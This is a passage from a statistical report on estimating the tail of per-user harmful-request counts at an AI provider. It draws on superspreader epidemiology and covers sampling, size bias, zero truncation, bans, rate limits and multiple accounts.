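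A few distinct groups of patients may explain the same data. Meehan, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models*, divided patients into superspreaders and less infectious "subspreaders", and fitted several versions of this model to 16 sets of counts for diseases including Ebola, smallpox and COVID-19. In 11 of the 16, at least one version scored better than the negative binomial. Testing several versions against one alternative gave the group models some advantage, although the comparison penalized extra parameters. For India, a model with three groups scored best. Each group in these models has an exponential tail, so even if a single negative binomial fits poorly, that does not by itself show that the distribution of rates is heavy-tailed.

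Meehan and colleagues also tested whether the superspreaders were simply the patients with symptoms. They found overwhelming evidence against this in 13 of the 16 cases and limited support for it in the other three. Providers may have similar difficulty defining the heavy group by an obvious label, such as whether an account pays for the service.

The right model can also depend on the setting. Faddy and Pettitt (2022), in *Comparisons of statistical distributions for cluster sizes in a developing pandemic*, studied the sizes of whole clusters of COVID-19 cases, which are not per-person counts because they include later rounds of infection. They supposed that after n additional infections, the next one arrives at a rate of

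a(n + b)^c

where a is a constant, not the tail exponent. When c = 1, the result is a negative binomial, as in the earlier example of users who escalate. When c is above 1, the rate grows faster and the tail is heavier.

The negative binomial was adequate for clusters in six settings, including schools, parties and religious gatherings. Household clusters followed a Poisson distribution. For workplaces, shared meals and large shared accommodation, Faddy and Pettitt needed a c above 1 (3.3, 4.0 and 1.2 respectively). These exact values are unreliable because each of the three settings had only 15 to 29 clusters and the data came partly from media reports. Still, the differences between settings suggest that a model that fits one kind of misuse may not fit another.

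### From infections to requests

The ξ of about 0.24 for COVID-19 is a poor default for harmful requests, whose tail could be much heavier up to the provider's rate limits. A patient can infect only the people they meet while infectious, and the largest count in Wong and Collins's data was 187, whereas a script can send thousands of requests in an hour if the provider allows it.

Circumstances also probably matter more for infections than for harmful use. A patient who infects dozens of people in a crowded, badly ventilated room might infect nobody at home. A user's harmful requests depend more on what that user wants, so users who make many of them may be more likely to continue. Later months of logs can test this, but epidemiologists usually see each patient's infectious period only once, so they can't easily tell an unusually infectious person from an ordinary one who was somewhere the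 disease spreads easily.

A provider also has the advantage of knowing how many users made no harmful requests. Falcó and Corral, who describe the evidence for a power law in COVID-19 as possibly weak, note that calculating an outbreak's chance of survival requires the whole population of cases, not just the large events. Similarly, a list of notorious accounts may show how quickly counts fall off above a threshold, but not what share of users reach it.

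Even when epidemiologists trace whole chains of infection, they may not know whether the last patients in a chain infected nobody or the tracing stopped. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving those patients out raises the estimates of k about tenfold, which makes patients look much more alike in how many people they infect.

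A researcher outside the company will often have data on only the notorious accounts. The Indian data helped settle the argument about COVID-19 because Daouia and colleagues could apply the same estimator to the published events and to a nearly complete record, tabulated in just 28 entries. A provider could make the same check possible without releasing any conversations by publishing a table of how many users made 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on harmful requests of one type.

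## What happens to the tail when only a fraction of requests is recorded?

A busy AI service may store only a sample of its requests, or run an expensive classifier on only some of them. Suppose that it records each request independently with probability p, whoever sent it. Statisticians call this thinning, and *A general framework for computation and estimation using the saddlepoint approximation* (2026) defines it in the same way. A user who made x requests then has a recorded count Y that follows a binomial distribution, so across all users

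P(Y = y) = Σ P(X = x) × [x! / (y! (x − y)!)] × p^y (1 − p)^(x−y)

where the sum runs over every x from y upwards. With p = 1%, a user who made 1,000 requests has about ten on record, and usually between 4 and 17. A user who made a single request has a 99% chance of leaving no trace.

### The three models after thinning

If a user's requests follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the recorded ones follow a Poisson distribution with mean pλ. Thinning therefore only multiplies each user's rate by p, so its effect on the models is easy to work out.

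For the negative binomial, the rates follow a gamma distribution. A gamma variable multiplied by p is still a gamma variable with the same shape, so k stays the same and the mean m becomes pm. *Subsampling scaling* (Levina and Priesemann, 2017) proves the same result directly from the formula for the counts.

Although k doesn't change, the recorded counts look much more like those of identical users. In the example with 100 million users, where m = 0.02 and k = 0.001, the variance of the full counts is 21 times their mean. After thinning to 1% it is only 1.2 times the mean, which an analyst could mistake for near-equality. Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026), in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, give a formula that avoids this mistake:

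variance = mean + Ω × mean²

Here Ω is the variance of the underlying rates divided by the square of their mean. For a negative binomial it equals 1/k. Ω doesn't depend on how many requests the service records, so estimating it lets us compare logs with different recording rates, as long as the variance is finite.

In the Poisson-lognormal, recording a fraction p of requests leaves the spread σ unchanged and shifts the log-mean μ by ln p, because ln(pλ) = ln λ + ln p. When p is 1%, the shift is −4.6.

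For a power law, the exponent survives in the tail. A large recorded count y almost always comes from a user who made about y/p requests, so the share of users with at least x recorded requests is close to

S(x/p) = p^a S(x)

With a = 1.10 and p = 1%, p^a is 0.0062. If the log omits users with no recorded requests, the result must also be divided by the share of users with at least one.

Robert and Segers prove a general version of this for insurance in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*. If the number of claims has a heavy enough tail, the total cost has the same tail as the number of claims multiplied by the average claim. Recorded requests are the special case in which each "claim" is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The theorem also covers some tails that fall faster than any power, including the lognormal's, so S(x/p) works there as well. S(x/p)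 fails for an exponential tail, because users with a large recorded count y mostly made fewer than y/p requests and by chance had more than a fraction p of them recorded.

Recording only a fraction of requests can change the shape of the distribution at small counts even when the tail keeps its slope. In *Sampling properties of random graphs*, Stumpf and Wiuf studied networks in which a researcher sees only a random part of the nodes, which thins the number of links at each node. They found a condition for a family of distributions to keep its form under thinning. If X is the count, then for every whole number r, the average of X(X − 1)…(X − r + 1) must equal the mean of X to the power r, times a constant that doesn't depend on the mean. The Poisson, exponential and negative binomial distributions meet this condition. An exact power law does not, so it is no longer a power law after thinning,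 although its tail stays parallel to the original on logarithmic axes. Stumpf and Wiuf also show that a lognormal distribution of the counts themselves changes its form. The Poisson-lognormal keeps its form because its lognormal describes the rates.

In the example, an exact power law with α = 2.10 has 4.3 times as many users with one request as with two, but in a 1% log the ratio is 12. The slope on logarithmic axes is −3.6 between one and two recorded requests, −2.9 between two and three, and still −2.2 at ten. Levina and Priesemann call these deviations from a power law "hairs" because they appear at the head of the distribution instead of the tail. Hairs are longer when p is smaller or α is larger, and they almost disappear as α approaches 1.

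### A 1% log of 100 million users

In the earlier example, the three models had the same mean of 0.02 harmful requests per user and the same 304,000 users with at least one. If the provider records 1% of requests, even the expected number of users in the log differs between models. The table gives the expected number of users at or above each recorded count.

| Recorded requests | Negative binomial | Poisson-lognormal | Power law |
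|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18,200 | 9,900 | 8,700 |
| 2 or more | 1,570 | 1,760 | 1,140 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 420 | 240 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 170 | 98 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 9 | 7 |

The log contains the most users under the negative binomial because that distribution has the most moderately active users. About 60,700 of its users made ten or more requests, and each has at least a 10% chance of appearing in the log.

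Under the power law, 98 users have ten or more recorded requests, although only 87 made 1,000 or more. The difference comes from users who made fewer than 1,000 requests but had an unusually large share of them recorded. A user who made 500 requests has about a 3% chance of having ten or more recorded, and there are more users around 500 than around 1,000.

The same recorded count implies very different totals under different models. A user with ten recorded requests made about 890 on average if the power law or the Poisson-lognormal is right, but only about 175 if the negative binomial is. For users with few recorded requests, the models agree more closely, but the totals vary widely from user to user. Under the power law, users with one recorded request made about 17 on average, but a quarter of them made only one.

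An analyst can still rule out the negative binomial. Suppose the power law is correct and the analyst chooses new values of m and k to match the expected numbers of recorded users and recorded requests. The negative binomial would then predict about 4,500 people with exactly one recorded request and almost nobody with 100, compared with 7,500 and seven under the power law.

Distinguishing the power law from the lognormal is much harder with the 1% log than with the complete log. In the complete log, a threshold of ten requests leaves 14,700 people under the power law, and the standard error of α is about 0.01. In the 1% log, a threshold of ten recorded requests leaves 98 people, and the standard error is 0.11. Lowering the threshold includes more people, but their counts no longer follow a power law. Even with the complete log, the comparison was usually inconclusive above a threshold of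 100 requests, which corresponds on average to one recorded request in the 1% log.

The lognormal and power-law columns do differ at small counts. About 82% of recorded users have exactly one recorded request under the lognormal, compared with 87% under the power law. An analyst can use this difference only by fitting the thinned version of each model, which requires a good estimate of p. A plain power law fitted to all recorded counts would be wrong even if the true counts followed a power law exactly.

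### Recording whole users instead

A provider could instead choose 1% of its users at random and record all their requests. This leaves the distribution of counts unchanged, including the small counts. Each selected user's count is accurate, so the analyst can fit any of the models directly.

Internet engineers have compared the two designs for network traffic, where a "flow" is a connection made up of packets. A flow corresponds to a user and a packet to a request. Tune and Veitch (2011), in *Fisher Information in Flow Size Distribution Estimation*, prove that sampling whole flows preserves far more information about the distribution of flow sizes than sampling packets. Routers rarely sample whole flows because they would have to look up every packet in a large table at high speed. Sampling whole users should be easier for an AI company, which usually knows which account sent a request.

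More data can't make up for the information that thinning destroys unless the analyst assumes a model. Murai, Ribeiro and colleagues (2012), in *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks*, tried to recover the original distribution without one, using emails from Enron. They counted how many people had written to each employee and kept each of these links with a probability of 25%. Increasing the number of observed people from 5,000 to 100,000 hardly reduced the error. When they kept 90% of the links, more data did help for small counts. They also prove that, for any tail heavier than an exponential, the error grows very quickly with the largest possible count once the probability of keeping a link falls below 50%. This applies even to estimates of the average if people with no recorded links are missing from the data.

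Whole-user sampling, however, misses most of the extreme users. Under the power law, a 1% sample of users would contain about 3,040 people with at least one harmful request, 11 with 100 or more, and on average 0.9 with 1,000 or more. The 1% log of requests would include nearly all of the 87 people who made 1,000 or more. If the power law holds from one request upwards, the sample of users gives the more precise exponent, with a standard error of about 0.02. But a provider that wants to find its heaviest users, or check whether the tail bends at very high counts, would learn more from the log of requests. A provider with room for twice as much data would do better to keep both than to double the size of either.

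### Thinning the data a second time

An analyst can remove more requests from an incomplete log and see how the tail changes. Levina and Priesemann developed this method to study whether the sizes of bursts of brain activity follow a power law when electrodes record only a tiny fraction of the cells involved.

The method uses S(x/p). If a power-law log loses half its recorded requests at random, the number of users with at least x requests left should equal the number who had at least 2x before. Levina and Priesemann thin the data by several amounts, rescale each curve accordingly, and check whether the curves coincide.

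The results for the example are below. The first thinning keeps 1% of requests and the second keeps half of those.

| Comparison | Negative binomial | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more before the second thinning | 22 | 330 |
| 2 or more after it | 440 | 540 |
| 20 or more before the second thinning | 0 | 43 |
| 10 or more after it | 0 | 45 |

At small counts, the negative binomial misses by a factor of 20. The power law misses by a factor of 1.6 because of the hairs, but the two numbers nearly agree at large counts. The random choice of requests adds noise, so the second thinning is worth repeating many times and averaging.

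The negative binomial fails because its exponential scale doesn't shrink in proportion to p. In the complete log the scale s is 20.5 requests. One per cent of that would be 0.2, but the actual scale of the 1% log is 0.56. For an exponential distribution that falls as e^(−λx), where λ is now the rate of decline, Levina and Priesemann give the new rate exactly:

λ′ = ln[1 + (e^λ − 1)/p]

When λ is much smaller than p, this is close to λ/p and the curves coincide, just as they do for a power law. In their example with λ = 0.001, the match was nearly perfect for every p above 1%. The test can therefore detect an exponential tail only if its scale is not too long compared with 1/p. If a provider records 10% of requests, a negative binomial with a scale of 1,000 requests would pass easily. The lognormal also passes, because Robert and Segers's theorem covers it. Curves that differ are good evidence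 against a power law, but several other heavy tails can also make them coincide.

Levina and Priesemann recorded from 58 sites in cultures of about 50,000 rat brain cells. The curves did not match in young cultures but matched well in mature ones. They concluded that the full mature networks would follow a power law over about six powers of ten, compared with about three in the recordings. That seems like a large extrapolation from this kind of evidence.

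The hairs also provide a way to estimate an unknown p, because the share of counts equal to one depends on p and α. In a simulated network of 1,024 cells, this method estimated the total number of cells to within 6%. But it assumes that the complete counts follow a power law all the way down to one, which a provider would rarely know.

### Do the standard tests still work?

The theory suggests that an analyst can still estimate the exponent from a thinned log. Chabchoub, Fricker and colleagues did this in *Inference of Flow Statistics via Packet Sampling in the Internet* (2008), using two hours of traffic from a French internet provider and keeping every hundredth packet. The tail of the original flows followed two power laws in succession, with a = 0.52 and then 1.81. The sampled packets gave 0.54 and 1.81. But only 5.7% of flows appeared in the sample, and almost all the information about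 moderate sizes came from recorded counts of two and three. To reconstruct the smaller flows, they had to assume, based on earlier measurements, that the sizes of these flows followed a geometric distribution.

Recognising the type of tail is harder than estimating its exponent. Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024), in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, tested the two methods from the dispute over scale-free networks. Broido and Clauset's method is based on likelihood. Voitalov and colleagues' method is based on extreme-value theory and classifies a tail as a power law only if three estimates of ξ exceed 1/4.

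Sormunen and colleagues generated sets of 100,000 or a million counts from power laws, lognormals, exponentials and stretched exponentials (whose tails fall as e^(−(λx)^β) with β below 1). They used only 10,000 counts for a few of the heaviest-tailed lognormals. They then kept between 10% and 100% of the requests (which they call links), repeated each setting 20 times, and recorded how often each method classified the result as a power law. With 20 repetitions, these rates have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

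With 100,000 original counts, two of the three extreme-value estimators stayed fairly accurate down to p = 10%. The Hill estimator, which was the third, and the maximum-likelihood estimate both drifted from the true exponent α as p fell, particularly for larger α. Starting with a million counts improved accuracy only slightly. The main problem was the threshold, because for α near 3 the likelihood method consistently set it to one, which includes the small counts that thinning distorts most. When the original distribution had no small counts, the errors were negligible even at p = 10%.

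The methods then made opposite mistakes:

| True distribution | Likelihood method, strictest standard | Extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Rejected most thinned samples | Accepted all |
| Exponential | Rejected all | Rejected all |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | Rejected all | Accepted some |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.3 | – | Accepted the vast majority |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | Accepted some | Usually accepted |
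| Stretched exponential, β = 0.3 | Rejected all | Accepted the majority |

The likelihood method falsely rejected power laws mainly because the low threshold pushed the estimate of α outside the required range of 2 to 3 and made the bootstrap test more likely to reject the fit. Sormunen and colleagues found that likelihood-ratio tests were more reliable than the bootstrap, both at accepting real power laws and at rejecting false ones. This is another reason to rely more on comparisons between models than on tests of a single model.

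*Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* reports a similar weakness in simulations without thinning. Maximum likelihood estimates of the exponent for discrete counts were typically off by 0.02 on exact power laws and by 0.37 on networks that only approach a power law at high counts. A thinned power law also approaches power-law form only gradually as counts rise, so an analyst should expect the larger kind of error.

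Most of the extreme-value method's false acceptances also occurred on complete data, so thinning did not cause them. Lognormal tails with a large σ approach their limiting ξ of zero extremely slowly. For a lognormal with μ = 2 and σ = 1, the local value of ξ falls below 1/4 at a count of about 73. With σ = 2, it does not fall below 1/4 until the count exceeds 17 million. Thinning made some lognormals slightly easier to recognise with this method, but it made the likelihood method's tests less effective.

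These simulations test easier conditions than a provider is likely to face. The smallest p was 10%, compared with 1% in the example, and the widest lognormal had a σ of 2, compared with 4.24. The extreme-value method could still be useful for separating heavy tails from exponential ones, which it did correctly every time.

### When a short window acts like thinning

A log that covers a week is also an incomplete record of the month. If each user has a constant rate and requests arrive independently, a user's count in a fraction f of the period follows a Poisson distribution with mean fλ, the same distribution that thinning with p = f produces. Under these assumptions, the results above apply, and a complete log of 7.2 hours is equivalent to a 1% sample of a 30-day month.

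Real misuse probably comes in bursts, which can change the result. One earlier explanation for the negative binomial was that identical users start occasional sessions of misuse at random, with about 6.6 harmful requests per session. If sessions are short, a 7.2-hour window contains nearly all of a session or none of it, so the number of sessions falls to 1% but their sizes stay the same. The counts still follow a negative binomial, but k falls to 1% of its old value while the scale s stays at 20.5 requests.

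| Cause of the negative binomial | Users with 1 or more in 7.2 hours | Users with 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between users | 18,200 | 0 |
| Random sessions | 3,040 | 607 |

Stable differences between users and random sessions of misuse can produce identical counts over a whole month, but comparing windows of different lengths can tell them apart. If differences between users are stable, k should be about the same in every window. If misuse comes in random sessions, k should rise in proportion to the length of the window. In the earlier version of escalation, where every user starts the month at the same rate and each request raises that rate, k also stays constant, but the first half of the month contains only 18% of the requests.

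Short time windows can also distort the tail. In a simulated network, Levina and Priesemann found that dividing the record into very short intervals split single bursts of activity into several, which made the distribution steeper and hid a true power law. Daily counts could similarly split a week-long campaign of misuse. However, Chabchoub and colleagues report that internet traffic may follow a single power law in a well-chosen window but several in one that is too long. An analyst with a month of data can easily repeat the fit for a day, a week and the whole month.

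Some logs contain a sample of whole conversations, with every request in them. The effect on the tail then depends on what makes some users heavy. If they have many conversations of ordinary length, sampling thins the number of conversations in the usual way and S(x) is multiplied by p^a. If a few very long conversations dominate the tail, each is either recorded in full or missed, and S(x) is multiplied by p instead. Robert and Segers describe both cases for insurance, where the tail of the total claim amount follows the heavier of two tails, that of the number of claims or that of their size. With p = 1%, the two factors are close when a is 1.10, at 0.6% and 1%. When a is 2 they are 0.01% and 1%, so using the wrong one would put the estimated number of extreme users off by a factor of 100.

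The recording rate may also change over time. If a provider records 10% of requests for half the month and 1% for the other half, users who send requests at a steady pace will have an average of 5.5% of them recorded. Users who were active in only one half will have their requests recorded at that half's rate, so two people with the same true count could have recorded counts that differ tenfold.

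If the recording rate p varies between users, they look more unequal than they are. Suppose that everyone makes harmful requests at the same rate, but the provider records 0.5% of requests from half of its users and 1.5% from the rest, perhaps because they use different apps. The recorded counts are then overdispersed, with Ω = 0.25, the same as for a negative binomial with k = 4. For a power law, uneven recording doesn't change the exponent as long as p is unrelated to how much people use the service, and p^a is replaced by its average over users. For a Poisson-lognormal, uneven recording adds the variance of ln p to σ² if p is lognormally distributed, so the fitted tail will be heavier than the true one.

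## How do selection, bans, split identities and classifier errors distort the tail?

Random thinning affects every request equally, so an analyst who knows p can work out its effect. Other distortions depend on who sent a request, or on how many requests that person had already sent. They can change the exponent of a power law or make one type of tail look like another.

### Finding users through their requests

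*Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the example of 100 students at lunch. They sit at 50 tables: 20 have one student, 15 have two, ten have three and five have four. The average table has two students. But if an interviewer asks every student how many people are at their table, the answers average 2.5, because larger tables supply more answers.

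The same thing happens when a researcher draws harmful conversations at random from a log and looks up how many each author had. Someone with 1,000 is 1,000 times as likely to turn up as someone with one. This is size-biased sampling. Among the authors, the share with a count of x is

P*(x) = x P(x) / m

where m is the mean count across all users. People with a count of zero never appear. The bias can also arise without anyone drawing requests. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) mentions surveys at shopping malls and fishing spots, where interviewers are more likely to meet people who stay longer. A provider that checks which accounts are active at a random moment would find too many heavy users for the same reason.

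For a power law, multiplying x^(−α) by x gives x^(−(α−1)), so α falls by one, from 2.10 to 1.10 in the example with 100 million users. Users with ten times as many requests are about 13 times rarer in the population but only 1.3 times rarer in the sample.

The effect on a negative binomial is easier to miss. *Bayesian Inference under Cluster Sampling with Probability Proportional to Size* (Makela, Si and Gelman, 2017) shows that the sampled counts equal one plus a negative binomial with dispersion k + 1. In the example k is 0.001, so the sample has a dispersion of 1.001, which suggests only moderate differences between users. If k were ten times larger, the sample's dispersion would be 1.01. An analyst could subtract one from the fitted value to estimate k, but the standard error is about 1.4/√n. With 10,000 sampled users that is 0.014, or 14 times the true k. The scale s stays at 20.5 requests,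 so the sample still shows how fast the far tail falls, but it gives almost no information about how unequal the users are.

For lognormal rates, Makela and colleagues' formula implies that σ stays the same and μ rises by σ². In the example, μ rises from −12.9 to 5.1, so half of all harmful requests come from users with rates above about 160 a month.

| Model | Users with any harmful request who made 100 or more | Authors of random harmful requests who made 100 or more |
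|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Poisson-lognormal | 0.6% | 55% |
| Power law | 0.4% | 59% |

(The 59% is a long-run average. Part of it comes from enormous users who would be absent in most months.)

The "plus one" in the negative binomial is the request that led the researcher to the user. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) derives the simplest case, in which a size-biased Poisson count is an ordinary Poisson count plus one. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, found much the same effect when he asked 1,206 male students in lecture audiences about their brothers and sisters. The children in their families were 60% male when the students themselves were counted and 50.3% male when they were not.

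### Undoing size bias

The correction is simple if the researcher knows each user's full count. *Cluster size distributions of discrete random fields* (2026) deals with points on a grid, where a random point is more likely to belong to a large cluster than a small one. The remedy is to divide the share of each size by that size, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The same correction gives a user with 50 requests a weight of 1/50 before rescaling.

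In an example from Rao, a 1966 survey of 3,000 tourists in Moroccan hotels found an average stay of 17.8 days, while 12,321 tourists leaving the country reported an average of 9.0. Tourists on long trips were more likely to be in a hotel when the interviewers came, but officials distrusted the hotel figure and discarded it instead of correcting it. Rao notes that the harmonic mean of the hotel answers (one divided by the average of 1/x, where x is each tourist's stay) would have given an estimate comparable to the one from the border. For harmful requests, the harmonic mean estimates the average number per user among users who made at least one.

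A weight of exactly 1/x is right only if the chance of selection is proportional to x, and often it isn't. If the researcher draws from all conversations, including harmless ones, then by Rao's general rule the chance of finding a user with x harmful requests is proportional to the average total use of people with that count. The result resembles ordinary size bias if people who misuse the model a lot also use it a lot, but the harmful counts are unbiased if total use is unrelated to misuse.

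The weight also changes if the researcher draws a large sample and lists each author once. If each harmful request has a chance β of entering the sample, the chance of listing its author is

w(x) = 1 − (1 − β)^x

If each request has a 1% chance (β) of putting its user on the list, a user with one request has a 1% chance of being listed, a user with 100 has a 63% chance, and a user with 1,000 has an almost 100% chance. Among light users, the chance of being listed is roughly proportional to the number of requests, while nearly all heavy users are listed. On a log-log plot of the listed users' counts, a power law with α = 2.10 would therefore have a slope of about −1.10 at small counts and −2.10 at large ones. An analyst might mistake this bend, which selection causes, for a real change in behaviour.

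Sometimes the weight has to be estimated from the data. Rao examined 303 families that researchers had located through a child with albinism. If a family's chance of selection were proportional to its number of affected children, about 122 of the families should have had exactly one. The actual number was 149, and a weight proportional to the square root of the number of affected children predicts 148.6. In general, a weight of x^b lowers a power law's α by b, so a square-root weight would lower α by 0.5, while a proportional weight would lower it by 1.

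Size bias is occasionally useful. Suppose a provider knows each user's total number of requests but has to pay reviewers to find the harmful ones. Arratia and colleagues describe a method, due to Midzuno, that the provider could use. It picks one user with probability proportional to total use, picks the rest of the sample uniformly at random, and divides the sample's harmful requests by its total requests. This gives an unbiased estimate of the share of all requests that are harmful, whereas the same calculation on an ordinary random sample of users gives a biased one.

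### Records that leave out the zeros

Many datasets contain only users whom a classifier or reviewer has flagged at least once. The shares are then

P(x) / (1 − P(0)) for x ≥ 1

This is zero truncation, which distorts the tail less than size bias does. Arratia and colleagues prove that, at any count, the survival function of a zero-truncated sample lies between those of the whole population and a size-biased sample.

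Leaving out users with no harmful requests divides the remaining probabilities by a constant, which doesn't change the shape of the tail. But fitting an ordinary negative binomial, which includes zeros, to the remaining users makes the tail look too light, even though all the heavy users are in the data. In the example, 304,000 of the 100 million users have at least one harmful request. An ordinary negative binomial fitted to those users alone gives a k of about 0.95 instead of 0.001 and predicts fewer than one user with 100 or more requests, when the true expected number is 137.

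*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter* (Lloyd-Smith, 2007) used simulations to measure the error in estimates of k. Each simulation had 10,000 datasets of 10 to 300 counts, with a true k between 0.1 and 10. Even complete small samples tended to overestimate k, because they often missed the rare large counts. This bias shrank as the samples grew. For k up to 1, about 100 counts were enough for an accurate estimate, and ten were far too few.

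Lloyd-Smith then deleted each zero with a probability of 20% or 50%. The estimates of k were again too high, but larger samples no longer helped, and often made the confidence intervals worse by narrowing them around the wrong value. By contrast, missing 20% or 50% of the events at random caused no lasting bias in k, as the theory of thinning predicts.

A provider would need far larger samples than these. Lloyd-Smith's lowest mean was 0.5 events per person, compared with 0.02 in the example. At that rate, a random sample of 300 users in the example would include on average only one with any harmful request.

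The standard remedy is to fit the truncated formula above. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Inferencing superspreading potential using zero-truncated negative binomial model*, applied it to COVID-19 patients because contact tracers may overlook people who caught the virus from an unknown source and infected nobody. Their data included 46 such patients from Hong Kong and none from mainland China.

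| Data | k, ordinary fit | k, zero-truncated fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Hong Kong | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Hong Kong without the 46 isolated patients | 0.55 | – |

The ordinary estimates differ a lot between the two places, and the truncated ones are close. Removing the 46 patients from the Hong Kong data raises the ordinary estimate from 0.42 to 0.55, which shows the bias directly. In simulations where Zhao and colleagues deleted 40% to 80% of the zeros, the truncated fit also came closer to the true k. (The likelihood formula printed in the paper is the one for whole chains of infection, not for the people whom one patient infects. But the ordinary estimates nearly match those of earlier studies of the same data, so the mistake is probably only in the text.)

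The truncated fit relies entirely on the negative binomial being right, because it estimates the number of users with zero harmful requests from the positive counts. Knowing that number is much better. Each user with no harmful requests adds only the factor P(0) to the likelihood, so outsiders can fit the full distribution if a provider publishes the counts for flagged users and the total number of users. Rao gives the general version. If a provider publishes exact counts only for users with ten or more harmful requests, and says how many users had fewer, the analyst multiplies the likelihood by P(X < 10) once for each of those users.

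An analyst who doesn't know the number of zeros can estimate k at both extremes, as *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* does for patients at the end of a chain. The true k should lie between the two estimates.

### Cases chosen for being notable

Published case studies of misuse go through a further stage of selection, because companies and journalists write about accounts that are interesting. If an account with x harmful requests has a chance w(x) of publication, the published counts follow

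P_w(x) ∝ w(x) P(x)

The chance of publication, w, is unknown, and the published counts depend only on the product of w and the true distribution. A power law with α = 3 and no selection gives the same distribution of published counts as one with α = 4 and w proportional to x, so collecting more cases would not distinguish them.

Selection distorts the tail less if a company publishes only the heaviest account from each of many groups of N users. The share of published accounts with at least x requests is then 1 − (1 − S(x))^N, which is close to N S(x) far out in the tail. A power-law tail therefore keeps its exponent, although light users drop out of the data. Real case studies are unlikely to follow this rule, since severe or novel cases also attract attention.

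Lloyd-Smith tested a related worry in epidemiology, that studying only outbreaks that grew large makes estimates of k too low because those outbreaks often began with a superspreader. When Lloyd-Smith kept only the simulated outbreaks that reached a given size, the estimates of k were not too low, but the estimated mean was too high. With a true mean of 0.5 infections per patient, the typical estimate was above 1. This is only partly reassuring for anyone using case studies of AI misuse, because the data on a large outbreak include all its ordinary patients as well as the superspreader, while a threat report usually describes only the notable account.

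### Bans and rate limits

Suppose that a provider has a fixed chance h of banning a user after each harmful request. To reach a count of x, a user must want to make at least x requests and must also escape a ban after each of the first x − 1. The observed survival function is therefore

S_obs(x) = S(x) (1 − h)^(x−1)

The second factor falls exponentially, with a scale of about 1/h requests. The table applies it to the power law from the example.

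| Requests | Users without bans | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 14,700 | 14,600 | 13,400 |
| 100 or more | 1,100 | 1,000 | 410 |
| 1,000 or more | 87 | 32 | 0 |
| 10,000 or more | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A 1% chance of a ban per request hardly changes the number of users with ten requests but removes almost everyone who would have made 1,000. This turns a power-law tail into a power law with an exponential cutoff. A negative binomial with k near zero has a similar shape, and with only about 410 people above 100 requests, Vuong's test would probably not distinguish the two. The negative binomial's fitted scale would mostly measure how quickly the provider bans people, so its forecast could be far too low if the provider relaxed enforcement.

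Bans don't always leave a visible cutoff, because some users are much harder to catch than others and make up a growing share of those who remain at high counts. As an extreme case, suppose that each user's h is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The average of (1 − h)^(x−1) is then exactly 1/x. This raises a power law's exponent by one but leaves it a power law, so you couldn't tell from the shape of the counts that bans had steepened it.

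Ban records make a correction possible. A ban cuts a user's count short, so it shows only that the user would have made at least x requests. Statisticians call this censoring. In the likelihood, a banned user contributes S(x) and everyone else contributes P(x). For a power law above a threshold u, the hand formula becomes

α̂ ≈ 1 + (number of users not banned) / Σ ln[xᵢ / (u − ½)]

where the sum still includes the banned users. In the earlier example, ten users made between 10 and 120 requests, and the estimate was 1 + 10/7.55 = 2.32. If the provider had banned the three heaviest, it would be 1 + 7/7.55 = 1.93. An α below 2 implies an infinite mean, so ignoring three bans out of ten users could change the conclusion completely. The correction assumes that, among users with the same count so far, the provider doesn't pick out those who would have continued longest. Experienced reviewers may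 do exactly that, in which case the true tail is even heavier.

A fixed limit on messages instead produces a spike in the counts at the limit c. Everyone who would have gone past c stops there, so the share of users at exactly c is S(c). *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) shows a spike of this kind in 531,044 conversations from 25 October 2022 on Chai, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. Users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and the spike is at conversations of 70 messages because some people used their whole allowance on one conversation.

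These are lengths of ordinary conversations, not counts of harmful requests per user, but a limit would affect both in the same way. The Chai distribution continues well past 70, presumably because paying users had no such limit. A single curve fitted to both sides of the spike would therefore combine two groups of users. It is better to fit the groups separately and treat a count at the limit as "at least 70".

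A daily limit is harder to detect in monthly counts. Someone limited to 70 messages a day can send up to 2,100 in 30 days, but few people reach the limit every day. The tail of the monthly counts would therefore bend downwards as it approached 2,100, without a spike, much as it would under a light-tailed model.

### Several accounts per person, and several people per account

Banned and restricted users often open new accounts, and others spread their requests across several accounts to avoid attention. In invented population B, introduced at the beginning of this report, the heaviest of 1,000 users made 250 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the top 1% of users made 55%. If the heaviest user had used 25 accounts with ten requests each, the top 1% of accounts would have made only 32%.

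The effect on a power law is often smaller. If everybody in the 100-million-user example divided their requests equally among ten accounts, each person with 1,000 requests would become ten accounts with 100. There would be about 870 accounts with 100 or more requests, compared with 1,100 people, and the exponent would be the same. To change the exponent, heavier users must have more accounts. If someone with x requests uses a number of accounts proportional to x^c, with c between 0 and 1, the new tail exponent is

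a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If c = 0.5, a user who makes a hundred times as many requests has ten times as many accounts. Splitting requests across accounts then raises an a of 2 to 3, but raises an a of 1.10 only to 1.20. When a is close to 1, very heavy users make so many requests that they still produce a lot of busy accounts after the split.

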